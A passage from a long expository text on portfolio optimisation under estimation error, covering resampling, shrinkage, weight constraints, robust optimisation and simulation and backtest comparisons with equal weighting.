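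The simulated portfolios also help with instability by showing how much the recommended portfolio would vary through noise alone. If most of them are further from the recommendation than the investor's current portfolio is, the investor has little reason to trade.

### Why averaging portfolios can help

For some years, portfolio resampling had supporters and simulation results but no general theory. Frahm (2014), in *A Theoretical Foundation of Portfolio Resampling*, supplied one for investors whose portfolio weights are statistically independent of the next period's returns. Frahm calls them noise traders. If returns are independent from one period to the next, as Kan and Zhou assumed, then any portfolio built only from past returns is independent of future ones, so the term includes even investors who use sophisticated methods to build such portfolios.

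Frahm's first theorem is that a risk-averse noise trader would do better, on average, by always holding the mean of the portfolios that the strategy might produce. For example, a trader who flips a coin to decide whether to buy a stock or sell it short has a mean position of zero. The trader's clients would be better off with no position, because the coin flip adds risk but no expected return. The proof is that, whatever returns occur, a risk-averse investor prefers the result of the mean portfolio to a gamble over the results of the separate portfolios. The gamble is the same for all possible returns because the trader's choice of portfolio is independent of them.

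The second theorem measures the gain. Let w be the portfolio that the investor chooses from the data, w̄ its average over all the datasets that might have occurred, and w* the best portfolio. Then

expected loss = (γ/2)(w̄ − w*)'Σ(w̄ − w*) + (γ/2) × average of (w − w̄)'Σ(w − w̄)

The first term is the bias, the loss that would remain if the investor always held the mean portfolio. The second is the variance, the loss from the scatter of portfolios around that mean. The estimated weights of a plug-in investor who knows Σ are right on average, so the bias is zero and the whole loss of 1.39% a month in the earlier ten-asset example is variance.

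An investor who could hold w̄ would avoid the variance entirely, but computing w̄ requires datasets that the investor never sees. Resampling replaces these with datasets simulated from the estimates, so the resampled portfolio still depends on the one real dataset, and its average may lie further from w* than w̄ does. Frahm shows that resampling helps a noise trader if and only if it reduces the variance by more than it increases the bias.

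A noise trader can also average portfolios from real data. Frahm proves that averaging two or more portfolios that the same strategy produced at different dates beats using only the latest one, provided that all of them are independent of the coming returns and follow the same distribution. An investor who re-estimates each month from the latest five years of data could average the past recommendations.

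### When averaging changes nothing or does harm

If the investor knows Σ and faces no constraints, the plug-in weights Σ⁻¹µ̂/γ are a linear function of the estimated means µ̂. The simulated means are centred on µ̂, so the simulated portfolios average out to the original portfolio. Resampling would leave the ten-asset investor with the same −0.72% a month.

Averaging without constraints also doesn't help when the investor has to estimate Σ, even though the weights are then no longer linear in the estimates. Estimating Σ inflates the average position by a factor of 120/108, and this factor applies a second time within the simulations. Kan and Zhou's formulas imply that the investor's average utility would fall from −1.32% to about −1.81% a month. An investor who aims for a fixed return instead of maximising utility avoids this second inflation. Wolf's *Resampling vs. Shrinkage for Benchmarked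 Managers* shows that when such an investor resamples the covariances and has no limits on the weights, the averaged portfolio is almost identical to the ordinary one. Michaud and Michaud agree that their method doesn't improve results without limits on the weights.

Limits on portfolio weights matter because they make the response to errors lopsided. Wolf gives the example of a stock that looks so unattractive that the optimiser would sell it short if it could, but instead gives it a weight of zero. The weight stays at zero in simulations where the stock looks even worse but may rise in those where it looks better, so the average weight is above zero. A stock that looks very attractive tends to lose weight for the corresponding reason. Both effects make the portfolio more diversified.

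Both Frahm and Wolf identify resampling as a case of bagging (short for "bootstrap aggregating"), a machine-learning method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging fits the same predictor to many resampled versions of a dataset and averages the predictions. It helps most when small changes in the data greatly change the fitted predictor, and mean-variance optimisers are generally this sensitive. Breiman also showed that bagging is not guaranteed to improve predictions, because the resampled data come from an estimate of the true distribution.

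Averaging can hurt an investor with real predictive information, whom Frahm calls a signal trader. The expected return on any strategy is

w̄'µ + the sum over assets of the covariance between the asset's weight and its return

The covariances are zero for a noise trader. Suppose instead that a fund is equally likely to gain 5% or lose 4% each month, and that an investor who always knows which will happen holds it only in the good months. This strategy earns 2.5% a month on average. Its mean portfolio, which always keeps half the money in the fund, earns only 0.25%, because averaging removes the variation in holdings that produces the other 2.25 percentage points.

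The danger from resampling depends on what the investor resamples. Wolf's version keeps the manager's current return forecasts fixed and resamples only the covariances, so the forecasts still influence every simulated portfolio. The danger is greater for an investor who uses a single long-run average in place of a strategy that responds to new information.

### Scherer's criticisms and the Michauds' replies

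Scherer (2002), in *Portfolio Resampling*, called resampling an interesting heuristic. He valued it as a way to see how estimation error affects the weights and to test whether two portfolios really differ, but he saw no theoretical reason why the averaged portfolio should be the best.

He also raised more specific problems. When short selling is banned, a very volatile asset gains weight from simulations in which it does well but cannot lose as much from those in which it does badly. The resampled frontier can also bend upwards in places, so a mixture of two neighbouring portfolios has a higher estimated return for the same risk than the frontier portfolio between them. And because every simulation starts from the same estimates, the error in those estimates affects all the simulated portfolios.

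In a letter to the journal titled *Portfolio Resampling*, Michaud and Michaud (2003) mostly pointed out that the procedure was patented. They answered the substance of the criticism in *Resampled Efficiency™ Fallacies* (Michaud and Michaud, 2004), arguing that resampling generalises mean-variance optimisation because it gives the ordinary result when the number of simulated observations is very large. They also noted that adding constraints to an ordinary optimiser, as most investors do, has no better theoretical justification than resampling.

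They used an extreme version of Scherer's volatile-asset example, in which Canadian shares had an estimated return of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 10,000%. They conceded that the riskiest resampled portfolio would have about 50% of its money in such an asset. But at the frontier's peak the allocation was never more than 2%, and they advise investors to stop there. This is a reasonable answer for an investor who knows about the peak, but it also confirms Scherer's warning that the aggressive end of the frontier needs care.

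In their 2007 article, Michaud and Michaud said that upward bends have no particular consequence, because there are always portfolios that look better under the original estimates. The bends may also mean the investor has run too few simulations. This defence fits their view that the original estimates deserve only limited trust.

The 2004 reply does not directly answer the point about inherited error. In the two-asset example, the true expected returns are both 6%, so neither asset should have a larger share. Resampling reduces the first asset's weight from 100% to 69%, but it cannot reveal whether the estimates favour the wrong asset or differ only by chance. Frahm's theorems answer part of Scherer's complaint about theory by explaining why averaging can reduce losses. They do not show that resampling is better than other ways of trading bias for variance, and Frahm sees no theoretical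 reason it should be.

### Scaling down the whole portfolio

The simplest way to make that trade is to hold a fraction c of the plug-in portfolio and put the rest in the riskless asset. If the investor knows Σ, the expected return is proportional to c and the risk penalty to c², so the averages from Kan and Zhou's analysis give

average out-of-sample utility = cθ²/γ − c²(θ² + N/T)/(2γ)

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best fraction:

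c = θ²/(θ² + N/T)

The scaling factor c is the ratio of the signal to the signal plus noise. In the ten-asset example, θ² is 0.04 and N/T is 0.083, so c is 0.32. Average utility rises from −0.72% to about 0.22% a month, compared with 0.67% for an investor who knows the true means. In Frahm's terms, scaling down raises the bias from zero to 0.30% and cuts the variance from 1.39% to 0.15%.

However, the investor does not know θ. Replacing µ with µ̂ in the formula for θ² gives an estimate that is too high by N/T on average, for the same reason that the in-sample utility is too high. In the example, the estimate averages 0.123 instead of 0.04. An investor who put 0.123 into the formula for c would get 0.60 and an average utility of only 0.06%. Subtracting the bias from the estimate can make it negative, so Kan and Zhou use an adjusted version that never falls below zero.

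When the investor must estimate Σ as well, the best c includes a second factor:

(T − N − 1)(T − N − 4)/(T(T − 2))

The second factor is 0.82 in the example, so the best c falls to 0.26 and gives an average utility of 0.20% a month, against −1.32% for the unscaled portfolio. This factor depends only on N and T, and Kan and Zhou prove that applying it alone always beats the plug-in rule. But it corrects only for errors in the covariances and gives the ten-asset investor an average utility of −0.65%, so most of the gain comes from the other factor, which depends on the unknown θ.

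Scaling changes how much is invested in risky assets but leaves their mix unchanged. Multiplying the weights by 0.32 is the same as raising the investor's risk aversion from 3 to about 9. Scaling doesn't help an investor who has to keep all the money in risky assets, and it doesn't correct a badly distorted mix.

### Shrinking the estimates

Philippe Jorion's method of 1986, known as Bayes–Stein estimation, does change the mix. It replaces each asset's estimated return with

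(1 − v)µ̂ᵢ + vµ̂_g

where µ̂_g is the estimated return of the minimum-variance portfolio, the portfolio of risky assets with the lowest estimated risk. The fraction v sets the amount of shrinkage and comes from the data:

v = (N + 2)/(N + 2 + Td²)

Here d² is the squared distance between the estimated returns and µ̂_g, measured relative to the covariances. If the estimated returns are widely scattered or the investor has a long history of returns, v is small and the estimates change little. Suppose that ten assets really have the same expected return and that the investor knows Σ. The term Td² then averages 9, which gives a v of 0.57. The method shrinks the differences between the estimates by a little over half, even though they are all noise, because the data cannot rule out real differences.

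Multiplying the shrunken returns by Σ⁻¹/γ gives 1 − v times the plug-in portfolio plus a position in the minimum-variance portfolio. This is why Kan and Zhou describe Jorion's method as a three-fund rule, which divides the money between the riskless asset, the estimated best risky portfolio and the minimum-variance portfolio. The third fund is useful because its weights do not depend on estimated returns, the noisiest inputs.

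Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf applied shrinkage to the covariance matrix. As Wolf explains, their estimator is

δF + (1 − δ)S

where S is the ordinary sample covariance matrix and F keeps the sample variances but gives every pair of assets the same correlation. A formula chooses δ from the data so as to make the estimated matrix as accurate as possible.

Suppose the average correlation is 0.5, two assets of equal risk have a sample correlation of 0.95, and δ is 0.4. Their shrunken correlation is 0.77, so 1 − ρ rises from 0.05 to 0.23. By the two-asset formula given earlier, the long-short bet on the gap between their estimated returns falls by a factor of 4.6. Shrinkage raises the lowest estimated variances, which belong to the combinations of assets that the optimiser would otherwise exploit most. It also keeps the estimated matrix invertible when the investor has more assets than observations,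 as long as F is invertible and δ is above zero. Wolf acknowledges that the formula for δ is designed to give an accurate covariance matrix, not directly to give the best portfolio.

### Why weight constraints act as shrinkage

Many investors ban short selling because of rules or costs, but Ravi Jagannathan and Tongshu Ma showed in 2003 that such a ban also shrinks the covariance matrix. Consider an investor who looks for the minimum-variance portfolio with no negative weights. At the solution, each asset has a number λᵢ that measures how strongly the ban binds. It is zero for any asset in the portfolio and zero or positive for the rest. The conditions for the solution are

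Σ̂w − λ = ν1

where 1 is a list of ones and ν is a constant. Now subtract λᵢ + λⱼ from the covariance of every pair of assets i and j, and 2λᵢ from each asset's variance. Because the weights add up to one and λᵢ is zero wherever the weight is not, the new matrix Σ̃ satisfies Σ̃w = ν1. This is the condition for the minimum-variance portfolio without any ban. The constrained portfolio is therefore the same one that an unconstrained optimiser would choose from the altered covariances.

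For example, suppose two assets have estimated standard deviations of 20% and 30% and a correlation of 0.9. The unconstrained minimum-variance portfolio holds 164% of the first and −64% of the second. With a ban on short selling, it holds only the first. The optimiser would also hold only the first without the ban if the second asset's estimated standard deviation were 25% and the estimated correlation were 0.8.

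The assets that an optimiser would sell short usually have high estimated covariances, and high estimates are more likely than others to be overestimates. Banning short sales can therefore improve the true result even when the best portfolio contains some short positions. But if the high covariances are real, the ban introduces a bias that more data will not remove.

### Robust optimisation

Shrinkage produces one set of cautious estimates. Robust optimisation keeps a whole set of plausible ones and judges each portfolio by the worst of them. For uncertain expected returns, researchers often use an ellipsoid centred on the estimate:

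U = all µ for which (µ − µ̂)'Ξ⁻¹(µ − µ̂) ≤ κ²

The number κ sets the size of the ellipsoid and the matrix Ξ sets its shape. The investor then solves

maximise over w: [lowest value of w'µ for any µ in U] − (γ/2)w'Σw

The lowest value has an exact formula, so the problem becomes

maximise over w: w'µ̂ − κ√(w'Ξw) − (γ/2)w'Σw

*Portfolio optimization in the presence of estimation errors on the expected asset returns* (Cornuéjols, Elçi and Köppe, 2022) uses the same penalty, κ√(w'Ξw), in a version of the problem that caps variance and prohibits short selling. The penalty grows with the size of the portfolio and is largest for positions whose expected returns are most uncertain.

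A natural choice for Ξ is Σ/T, which describes the sampling errors in average returns. Without constraints, the solution is then the plug-in portfolio multiplied by

1 − κ/(θ̂√T)

or zero if this is negative, where θ̂² = µ̂'Σ⁻¹µ̂. Robust optimisation with this ellipsoid is therefore another way of scaling down.

The formula also shows that a confidence level suited to a statistical test can make a portfolio too conservative. In the ten-asset example, an ellipsoid that contains the true expected returns 95% of the time needs a κ of 4.3. At a typical θ̂ of 0.35, the multiplier is then negative, and the investor holds no risky assets because the ellipsoid includes the possibility that every expected return is zero. This happens in about three samples out of four. To match the best scaling factor of 0.32 at a typical θ̂, the investor would need a κ of about 2.6, which gives an ellipsoid that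 contains the true expected returns only about 25% of the time.

A second objection is that the method is just another form of shrinkage. Cornuéjols and colleagues point out that if Ξ is proportional to Σ and the investor takes all the risk that the cap allows, the penalty is the same for every candidate, so the robust portfolio is identical to the ordinary one. They also cite Scherer (2007), who showed that this choice of Ξ is equivalent to well-known shrinkage methods. In *A Robust Approach to Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, Lassance, Martín-Utrera and Simaan (2021) derive a similar equivalence for investors who keep all their money in risky assets, where greater ambiguity about expected returns has the same effect as a stronger tilt towards the minimum-variance portfolio.

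Other shapes do change the mix of assets. In the two-asset illustration with estimates of 7% and 5%, the plug-in weights were 69% and −14%. If Ξ treats the errors in the two estimates as independent and equally large, and κ times the typical error is one percentage point, the robust weights are about 48% and 3%. The true utility rises from 1.25% to 1.54%, close to the maximum of 1.67%. The penalty mainly shrinks the long-short bet, which the variance term hardly restrains. This shape suits an analyst whose forecasts are equally uncertain for similar assets. If the estimates came from a long history of returns, it would overstate the uncertainty about the difference between two highly correlated assets.

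Cornuéjols and colleagues prove that, for any set of estimates, some ellipsoid with independent errors, possibly of different sizes, brings the portfolio's true expected return as close as one likes to the best attainable. Restricting the ellipsoid to independent errors therefore need not lower that return much. But their proof constructs the ellipsoid from the true best portfolio, which the investor does not know, so it does not show how to choose the error sizes from data.

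Lassance and colleagues apply worst-case reasoning to an estimated portfolio's out-of-sample utility. They mix the plug-in and minimum-variance portfolios to maximise average utility minus a multiple of its standard deviation. In a calculation based on 25 stock portfolios and 120 months of data, this mixture has 3.6% lower average utility than the mixture that maximises the average alone, but its utility varies 21% less from sample to sample. An investor with only one sample may well prefer this mixture.

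### Uncertainty about the whole distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation extends the worst case from the expected returns to the entire probability distribution of returns. *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (Hu, 2026) studies two ways of defining which distributions are plausible. One uses φ-divergences, such as KL divergence. The worst case then reweights the observed returns, giving more probability to bad periods and less to good ones. The other uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the observed returns would have to move to produce another distribution, so the worst case can include returns that never occurred in the data.

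Variance makes these problems awkward, because it depends on the square of the average return and is therefore not itself a simple average. Hu avoids this by writing the variance of a portfolio's return R as

the minimum over t of the average of (R − t)²

For any fixed t, this is an ordinary average, so standard methods can find the worst distribution. The nested problem of finding the best portfolio under the worst distribution then becomes a single optimisation that a computer can solve.

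Hu also examines how sampling errors affect the optimised result when the investor uses the sample estimates directly. Under certain conditions, the error in the estimated minimum variance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much data. The size of the error depends on the first four moments of the returns, and the usual normal approximation can fail when the tails are so fat that the fourth moment does not exist. Adding a penalty on the weights does not change the rate at which the error shrinks, but it is useful in the moderate samples that investors actually have.

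Even here, optimising for the worst case often amounts to a form of shrinkage. Jose Blanchet and colleagues showed in 2022 that, with a Wasserstein set based on straight-line distance, the investor minimises the portfolio's estimated standard deviation plus a multiple of √(w₁² + w₂² + …). When the weights must add up to one, this term is smallest for equal weights, so a larger set of plausible distributions moves the portfolio closer to equal weights. Hu's approach gives a simpler proof and covers a slightly more general problem.

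## Simulations and market backtests of portfolio methods

Researchers use simulations and backtests to check whether resampling, shrinkage and robust optimisation improve true performance. In a simulation, they invent a market, so they know its true expected returns and covariances. In a backtest, they apply each method to historical returns, month by month, using only the data an investor would have had at the time.

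### Simulations with a referee

J. D. Jobson and Bob Korkie published a simulation in 1981 whose design later researchers copied. The researcher sets the true parameters, generates a history of returns from them, and uses only that history to build a portfolio with each method being compared. The researcher then scores the portfolios with the true parameters, much as AI researchers use a "gold" reward model in place of true human preferences. Repeating the process with many histories averages out the luck of any single one. Michaud and Michaud cite the 1981 result as evidence that equal weighting beats optimised portfolios when the weights are unconstrained.

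Michaud ran a game of this sort in *Efficient Asset Management* to compare ordinary and resampled portfolios. Herold and Maurer (2006) describe the resulting gain in Sharpe ratio as slight. In the 2007 version, Michaud and Michaud used the 20 American stocks described earlier. The referee took their average returns and covariances from 1997 to 2006 as the true parameters, and neither player could sell short. The ordinary optimiser's frontier looked better on the simulated data, but under the true parameters the resampled portfolios earned roughly the same return with less risk.

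The expected returns treated as true in this game are themselves estimates. The referee assigns Network Appliance 55% a year and Ryder System 13% because those were their averages over one decade. With 20 stocks and 120 months, the upward bias in θ² noted earlier is 0.17, about four times the θ² of 0.04 in the ten-asset example. The differences between stocks are therefore probably larger in the simulated market than in the real one. This makes optimisation look more useful than it is, but it does not obviously favour resampling, since large true differences help an optimiser that uses its estimates without allowing for their error.

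Michaud and Michaud concede that they cannot prove resampling superior for every possible set of true market parameters. They also exclude sets that make no financial sense to them, such as those with a negative expected return on an asset the investor cannot sell short. The rule is reasonable, but it leaves the tester to decide which markets to include.

### Resampling against Bayesian estimation

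An optimiser that ignores estimation error is a weak benchmark. In *Resampled Frontiers vs Diffuse Bayes* (2003), Markowitz and Usmen compared resampling with a Bayesian player. The player starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible expected returns and covariances, and updates it with the data. It then optimises for the predictive distribution, which describes next period's returns and allows for the remaining uncertainty about the parameters. The prior in this experiment was diffuse, meaning it favoured no particular values.

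The referee generated ten truths about eight asset classes and 100 histories from each. The Michaud player resampled the ordinary estimates without improving them first. New Frontier Advisors, Michaud's firm, says the players chose three portfolios for each truth, which gave 30 comparisons. Resampling won all 30, although Markowitz and Usmen had expected the opposite. Frahm quotes their comment that the results were "something of a crisis for the theoretical foundations of portfolio theory".

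The choice of prior makes the result less alarming. DeMiguel and colleagues note that a standard diffuse prior leaves the expected returns at their sample averages and multiplies the covariance matrix by 1 + 1/T. With 120 months of data, this raises the estimated variances by only 0.8%, so the portfolio is almost identical to the plug-in portfolio. If the prior in the 2003 experiment behaved similarly, the Bayesian player had hardly any protection against noise, and the game nearly repeated Michaud's original comparison.

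A method that pulls the expected returns towards each other, as Jorion's does, should compete better with resampling, but test results conflict. Michaud and Michaud (2008), in *Defense of Markowitz-Usmen*, report that resampling also outperformed James–Stein estimation, a shrinkage method. Frahm cites a 2006 simulation by Scherer in which James–Stein estimation did better. Scherer also remarked that for any distribution of returns, some prior beats resampling, and for any prior, resampling wins under some distribution.

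Harvey, Liechty and Liechty (2008), in *Bayes vs. Resampling*, replayed the 2003 game. They argued that the original algorithm had handicapped the Bayesian player by using a rough approximation of the predictive distribution, so they substituted a more standard algorithm. According to Frahm, they also changed the priors. Frahm describes the replay as a win for the Bayesian player, while Michaud and Michaud call it roughly a tie. With these changes, the clean sweep disappeared on either account.

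Michaud and Michaud objected to how the replay computed the resampled portfolios. Their recommended method matches portfolios by their rank along each simulated frontier, as described earlier. Harvey and colleagues instead averaged the portfolios that an investor with a fixed level of risk aversion would pick from each frontier. They also used 500 simulations for resampling but 25,000 for the Bayesian estimates.

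The complaint about the number of simulations is the weaker one. An average of 500 independent portfolios has 1/500 of the variance of a single one, so the remaining noise should do little harm to the player's results. The matching method could matter more, because the same level of risk aversion can lead to very different portfolios on different frontiers. *Parameter Uncertainty in Asset Allocation* (2011), a chapter on the same competition, describes another difference between the players. The Bayesian investor maximises a utility based on predicted returns, while the Michaud investor's utility is based on parameter estimates. The game therefore compares two complete procedures and cannot isolate the effect of averaging.

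Harvey and colleagues also proposed a new game that they considered more relevant to the average investor, who allocates money one period ahead. The referee in the original game scores each portfolio with the true parameters, whereas the new game uses returns from the predictive distribution implied by the simulated history. The Bayesian player always won the new game. Michaud and Michaud argue that it is an in-sample test, because the asset that did best in the simulated history has the highest expected return by construction.

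They have a point, because if returns follow a Bayesian player's predictive distribution, that player's portfolio is optimal by definition. Winning under those rules therefore doesn't show how the player would do when the prior is wrong. The original game has the opposite limitation, since its ten truths need not resemble anything likely under the prior, and the Bayesian player might have done better with ten others.

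Becker, Gürtler and Hibbeln (2015), in *Markowitz versus Michaud*, reopened the argument with a study in which, as Frahm reports, ordinary optimisation outperformed resampling on average. A response from Michaud's firm, *Comment on “Markowitz versus Michaud”* (Esch, Michaud and Michaud, 2015), describes three versions of the simulation, each with ten stocks. One allowed unlimited short selling, another banned short selling but let the investor hold a riskless asset, and a third required the investor to hold only stocks, with no short selling.

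The result for the version with unlimited short selling was almost inevitable, since averaging does not help without limits on the weights. Esch and colleagues also dismiss the version with a riskless asset as irrelevant, which is less convincing because many investors can hold something close to one. They object that the simulation of the fully invested version used fixed risk aversion. With volatile stocks, an investor with fixed risk aversion picks the safest portfolio on many simulated frontiers and the riskiest on many others, so the average is a mixture of extremes. Frahm, who has no stake in the product, agrees that this study and the 2008 replay share a drawback in how they implement resampling.

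Esch and colleagues say that a preliminary replication with the recommended method completely reversed the outcome, but they give no figures. Two years later, Michaud, Michaud and Esch (2017) repeated in *Reply to “Reply to ‘Comment on “Markowitz versus Michaud”’”* that an error in the resampling calculation had invalidated all the results. The simulations support resampling over ordinary optimisation when there are limits on the weights and the tester matches portfolios by rank. Whether resampling beats a well-chosen shrinkage method depends on how closely the simulated market matches each method's assumptions.

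### Fourteen models against equal weighting

Equal weighting requires no estimates, so it is a natural benchmark for methods that do. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 models against it on seven sets of monthly returns. None did consistently better on Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return or turnover. The certainty-equivalent return is the utility U of the earlier sections, here with a risk aversion of 1, and turnover is the share of the portfolio the investor trades each month. In the 2006 draft, they stress that they meant to provide a benchmark, not to recommend equal weighting as a strategy.

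According to that draft, DeMiguel and colleagues estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, recorded each portfolio's return in the following month, then moved the window forward by a month and repeated this until the data ended. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for the plug-in portfolio and equal weighting in three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Plug-in, in-sample | Plug-in, out-of-sample | Equal weighting |
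|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International stock indices | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value, plus four factors | 0.54 | −0.003 | 0.18 |

The in-sample figure that DeMiguel and colleagues use to represent what an investor could achieve without estimation error is too high. The drop from 0.38 to 0.08 therefore combines an inflated forecast with a loss of performance, and a backtest cannot separate the two because nobody knows the true best Sharpe ratio. The comparison with equal weighting avoids this problem, and the plug-in portfolio performed worse than equal weighting out of sample on every dataset.

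The plug-in weights were often absurd. In a dataset of US industries, they ranged from about −3,800,000% to 970,000%. This is partly because the test divides every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to 100%, to isolate the choice among risky assets. When the long and short positions nearly cancel, this sum is close to zero, and the division inflates every position enormously. An investor who could keep money in cash would have no reason to rescale the weights this way. But DeMiguel and colleagues say their conclusions were similar when they included the riskless asset.

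Jorion's Bayes–Stein method did only slightly better than the plug-in rule. It moved the estimated returns between 31% and 66% of the way towards their common target, depending on the dataset, but its weights stayed much closer to the plug-in weights than to the in-sample optimum. The minimum-variance portfolio, which ignores expected returns, did better. In the international dataset, its weight in the world index stayed between −140% and 124%, while the plug-in weight reached tens of thousands of per cent in both directions.

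The model that ranked highest on Sharpe ratio was a minimum-variance portfolio in which each asset's weight had to be at least half of what equal weighting would give it. With ten assets, for example, each weight had to be at least 5%. This portfolio beat equal weighting in four of the six datasets for which the draft reports results, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. Equal weighting ranked above all the optimised portfolios on out-of-sample certainty-equivalent return.

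The 14 models omit some of the remedies described earlier, including resampling. DeMiguel and colleagues left out Ledoit and Wolf's covariance shrinkage because Jagannathan and Ma had found that a ban on short selling works almost as well. They report no separate results for a robust portfolio that mixes the plug-in and minimum-variance portfolios, reasoning that its performance must lie between theirs, but a mixture of two portfolios can do better than either. The study is therefore strong evidence against the plug-in rule and the particular corrections it tested, but weaker evidence against correcting for estimation error in general.

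### How much data optimisation needs to beat equal weighting

DeMiguel and colleagues extended Kan and Zhou's formulas to explain these results. Let θ be the best attainable Sharpe ratio and θₑ the Sharpe ratio of the equally weighted portfolio, both measured monthly. If the investor knows Σ, the plug-in rule beats equal weighting on average only when

θ² − θₑ² > N/T

The left side is what perfect optimisation would add, and the right side is the loss from estimating N expected returns from T months of data. When the investor must also estimate Σ, the condition becomes kθ² − θₑ² > cN/T, where k and c are Kan and Zhou's factors from earlier. The formula assumes that the equal-weighting investor divides money between the equally weighted portfolio and cash in the best proportion, which gives equal weighting a small advantage.

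DeMiguel and colleagues summarise the answer for the US stock market as around 3,000 months of data for 25 assets and about 6,000 months for 50. Those are 250 and 500 years. The draft gives results for other Sharpe ratios as well:

| Best Sharpe ratio | Equal weighting's Sharpe ratio | Months needed, 25 assets | Months needed, 50 assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 270 | 530 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
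| 0.15 | 0.08 | over 1,600 | over 3,200 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | over 3,000 | over 6,000 |

The famous figures come from the bottom row, where equal weighting achieves four fifths of the best Sharpe ratio. An investor with 25 assets that fitted the top row would need 22 years of data. But the Sharpe ratio of 0.40 comes from in-sample results, so it is probably too high.

The same formula shows that errors in expected returns do more harm than errors in covariances. For the 25 assets in the bottom row, an investor who knew the expected returns and had to estimate only the covariances would need about 150 months of data, while one who knew the covariances but had to estimate the expected returns would need almost 3,100. This agrees with Chopra and Ziemba's 1993 simulations, although Michaud and Michaud maintain that investors should not neglect errors in risk estimates.

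No such formula exists for most of the corrected methods, so DeMiguel and colleagues simulated 2,000 years of monthly returns. In their simulated market, a single factor moves all the stocks, and each stock also fluctuates independently, with an average standard deviation of 20% a year. Equal weighting is nearly optimal under these settings. With ten assets its Sharpe ratio is 0.136, against a best possible 0.148, and with 50 assets it is 0.147. Optimisation can therefore add very little, and the formula gives a break-even point of 3,022 months for ten assets and 158,043 months for 50.

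When DeMiguel and colleagues raised the assets' independent fluctuations from 20% to 75% a year and changed nothing else, the best possible Sharpe ratio stayed the same, but equal weighting's fell to 0.084 with ten assets. The plug-in rule then beat equal weighting with 360 months of data, and the minimum-variance portfolio beat it with 120. The researchers regard 20% as typical of US stocks and chose 75% to find conditions in which equal weighting does badly.

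### A replication with twenty more years of data

The original data ended in 2004, before the financial crisis and the pandemic. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study on six updated datasets that run to 2023. They subtracted trading costs of 0.5% of the amount traded. With a 120-month window, the alternatives beat equal weighting on Sharpe ratio by a statistically significant margin 19 times, compared with 5 in the original paper. On certainty-equivalent return they did so 12 times, compared with 2. But no strategy won on every dataset and measure, and Gelmini and Uberti conclude that the original finding holds.

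The nineteen wins come from 72 comparisons, twelve strategies on each of six datasets, and include wins at the 10% significance level. About seven wins could therefore occur by chance even if every strategy were exactly as good as equal weighting. The comparisons also overlap heavily, because many of the strategies are variants of one another and use the same returns.

Twelve of the 19 wins come from the two datasets of US stocks grouped by size and value, where the in-sample Sharpe ratios were among the highest. None come from the dataset with only three assets. This pattern partly fits the condition θ² − θₑ² > N/T, which favours optimisation when the best portfolio is much better than the equally weighted one. The three-asset dataset has the lowest N/T, but its best in-sample Sharpe ratio was 0.17, compared with 0.15 for equal weighting.

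The length of the window also mattered, as the formula predicts. The number of significant wins on Sharpe ratio fell to 8 with a 60-month window and rose to 24 when the strategies used all the data available at each date. These results partly support Kritzman, Page and Turkington, who had blamed short samples for optimisation's poor record. Longer samples helped most of the strategies, but even then none won everywhere.

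Gelmini and Uberti attribute the larger number of wins to higher volatility in recent decades. They cite the original paper's remark that optimisation would do relatively better if asset-specific volatility were much higher. This explanation is uncertain, because a crisis like the one in 2008 raises both shared and asset-specific volatility, and only the latter makes equal weighting a poor choice.

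They also added a strategy that the 2009 paper had not considered, the equal risk contribution portfolio, in which each asset accounts for the same share of the portfolio's total risk. With the 120-month window, it had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal weighting in three of the six datasets, but the differences were small. In the industry dataset, for instance, its Sharpe ratio was 0.231, compared with 0.221 for equal weighting.

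The choice of performance measure can reverse the ranking of two portfolios. In the dataset that combines stocks grouped by size and value with four factors, the plug-in portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 after costs, compared with 0.19 for equal weighting. But its certainty-equivalent return was only 0.34% a month, compared with 0.80% for equal weighting. These figures imply that the plug-in portfolio had very low risk and a low return. An investor would prefer equal weighting unless they could borrow cheaply to hold more of the plug-in portfolio.

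The choice of datasets probably helps equal weighting. Most of the assets in both studies are already portfolios, such as industries, country indices or groups of stocks of similar size. Gelmini and Uberti note that this reduces the differences in risk between the assets. It also removes much of the company-specific volatility that made equal weighting a poor choice in the simulation above. Tests on individual stocks, or on a mix of stocks, bonds and commodities, could produce different results. But individual stocks would not necessarily favour optimisation, because there are many more of them, which would raise N/T.

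### Investors who can forecast

All these tests give the optimiser only past returns. An investor with other information faces a different trade-off, and modest forecasting ability is enough to make optimisation worthwhile, for the reasons shown in the earlier mathematics.

Regroup the assets into N uncorrelated portfolios with a variance of one, as before, and suppose that the investor knows Σ. Estimating each portfolio's average return from T months of data costs 1/(2γT) in utility. Now suppose that the investor also has a forecast of how each portfolio's next monthly return will differ from its average, and that the correlation between forecast and outcome is c. Holding more when the forecast is high and less when it is low, in the right proportion, adds c²/γ to the average return and c²/(2γ) to the risk penalty. The net gain is about c²/(2γ) for each portfolio, so forecasting makes up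 for the estimation error when

c > 1/√T

With 120 months of data, the correlation has to exceed 0.09. A forecast with a correlation of 0.09 explains less than 1% of the monthly variation in returns. If an investor's correlation is above 0.09 on every asset, adding assets also has the opposite effect from before, because each new asset adds more utility than its estimation error takes away.

This calculation ignores trading costs, which could be large for a portfolio that changes every month. It also assumes that investors know how good their forecasts are. An investor who makes forecast-based bets at twice the optimal size gains nothing from them, because the risk penalty rises with the square of the bet, and still larger bets leave the investor worse off than making none. The backtests of equal weighting show that ten years of past returns are a poor substitute for forecasting skill, not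 that optimisation is useless to a skilled forecaster.

### What market data can say about resampling

Fletcher and Hillier published a backtest of resampling in 2001. Frahm reports that they used international equity indices from 1983 to 2000 and tried four ways of estimating expected returns, including James–Stein shrinkage. Resampling did slightly better than ordinary optimisation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Frahm reports that Herold and Maurer likewise found no significant improvement in the Sharpe ratio, using a long history of US stocks and a shorter history of European stocks.

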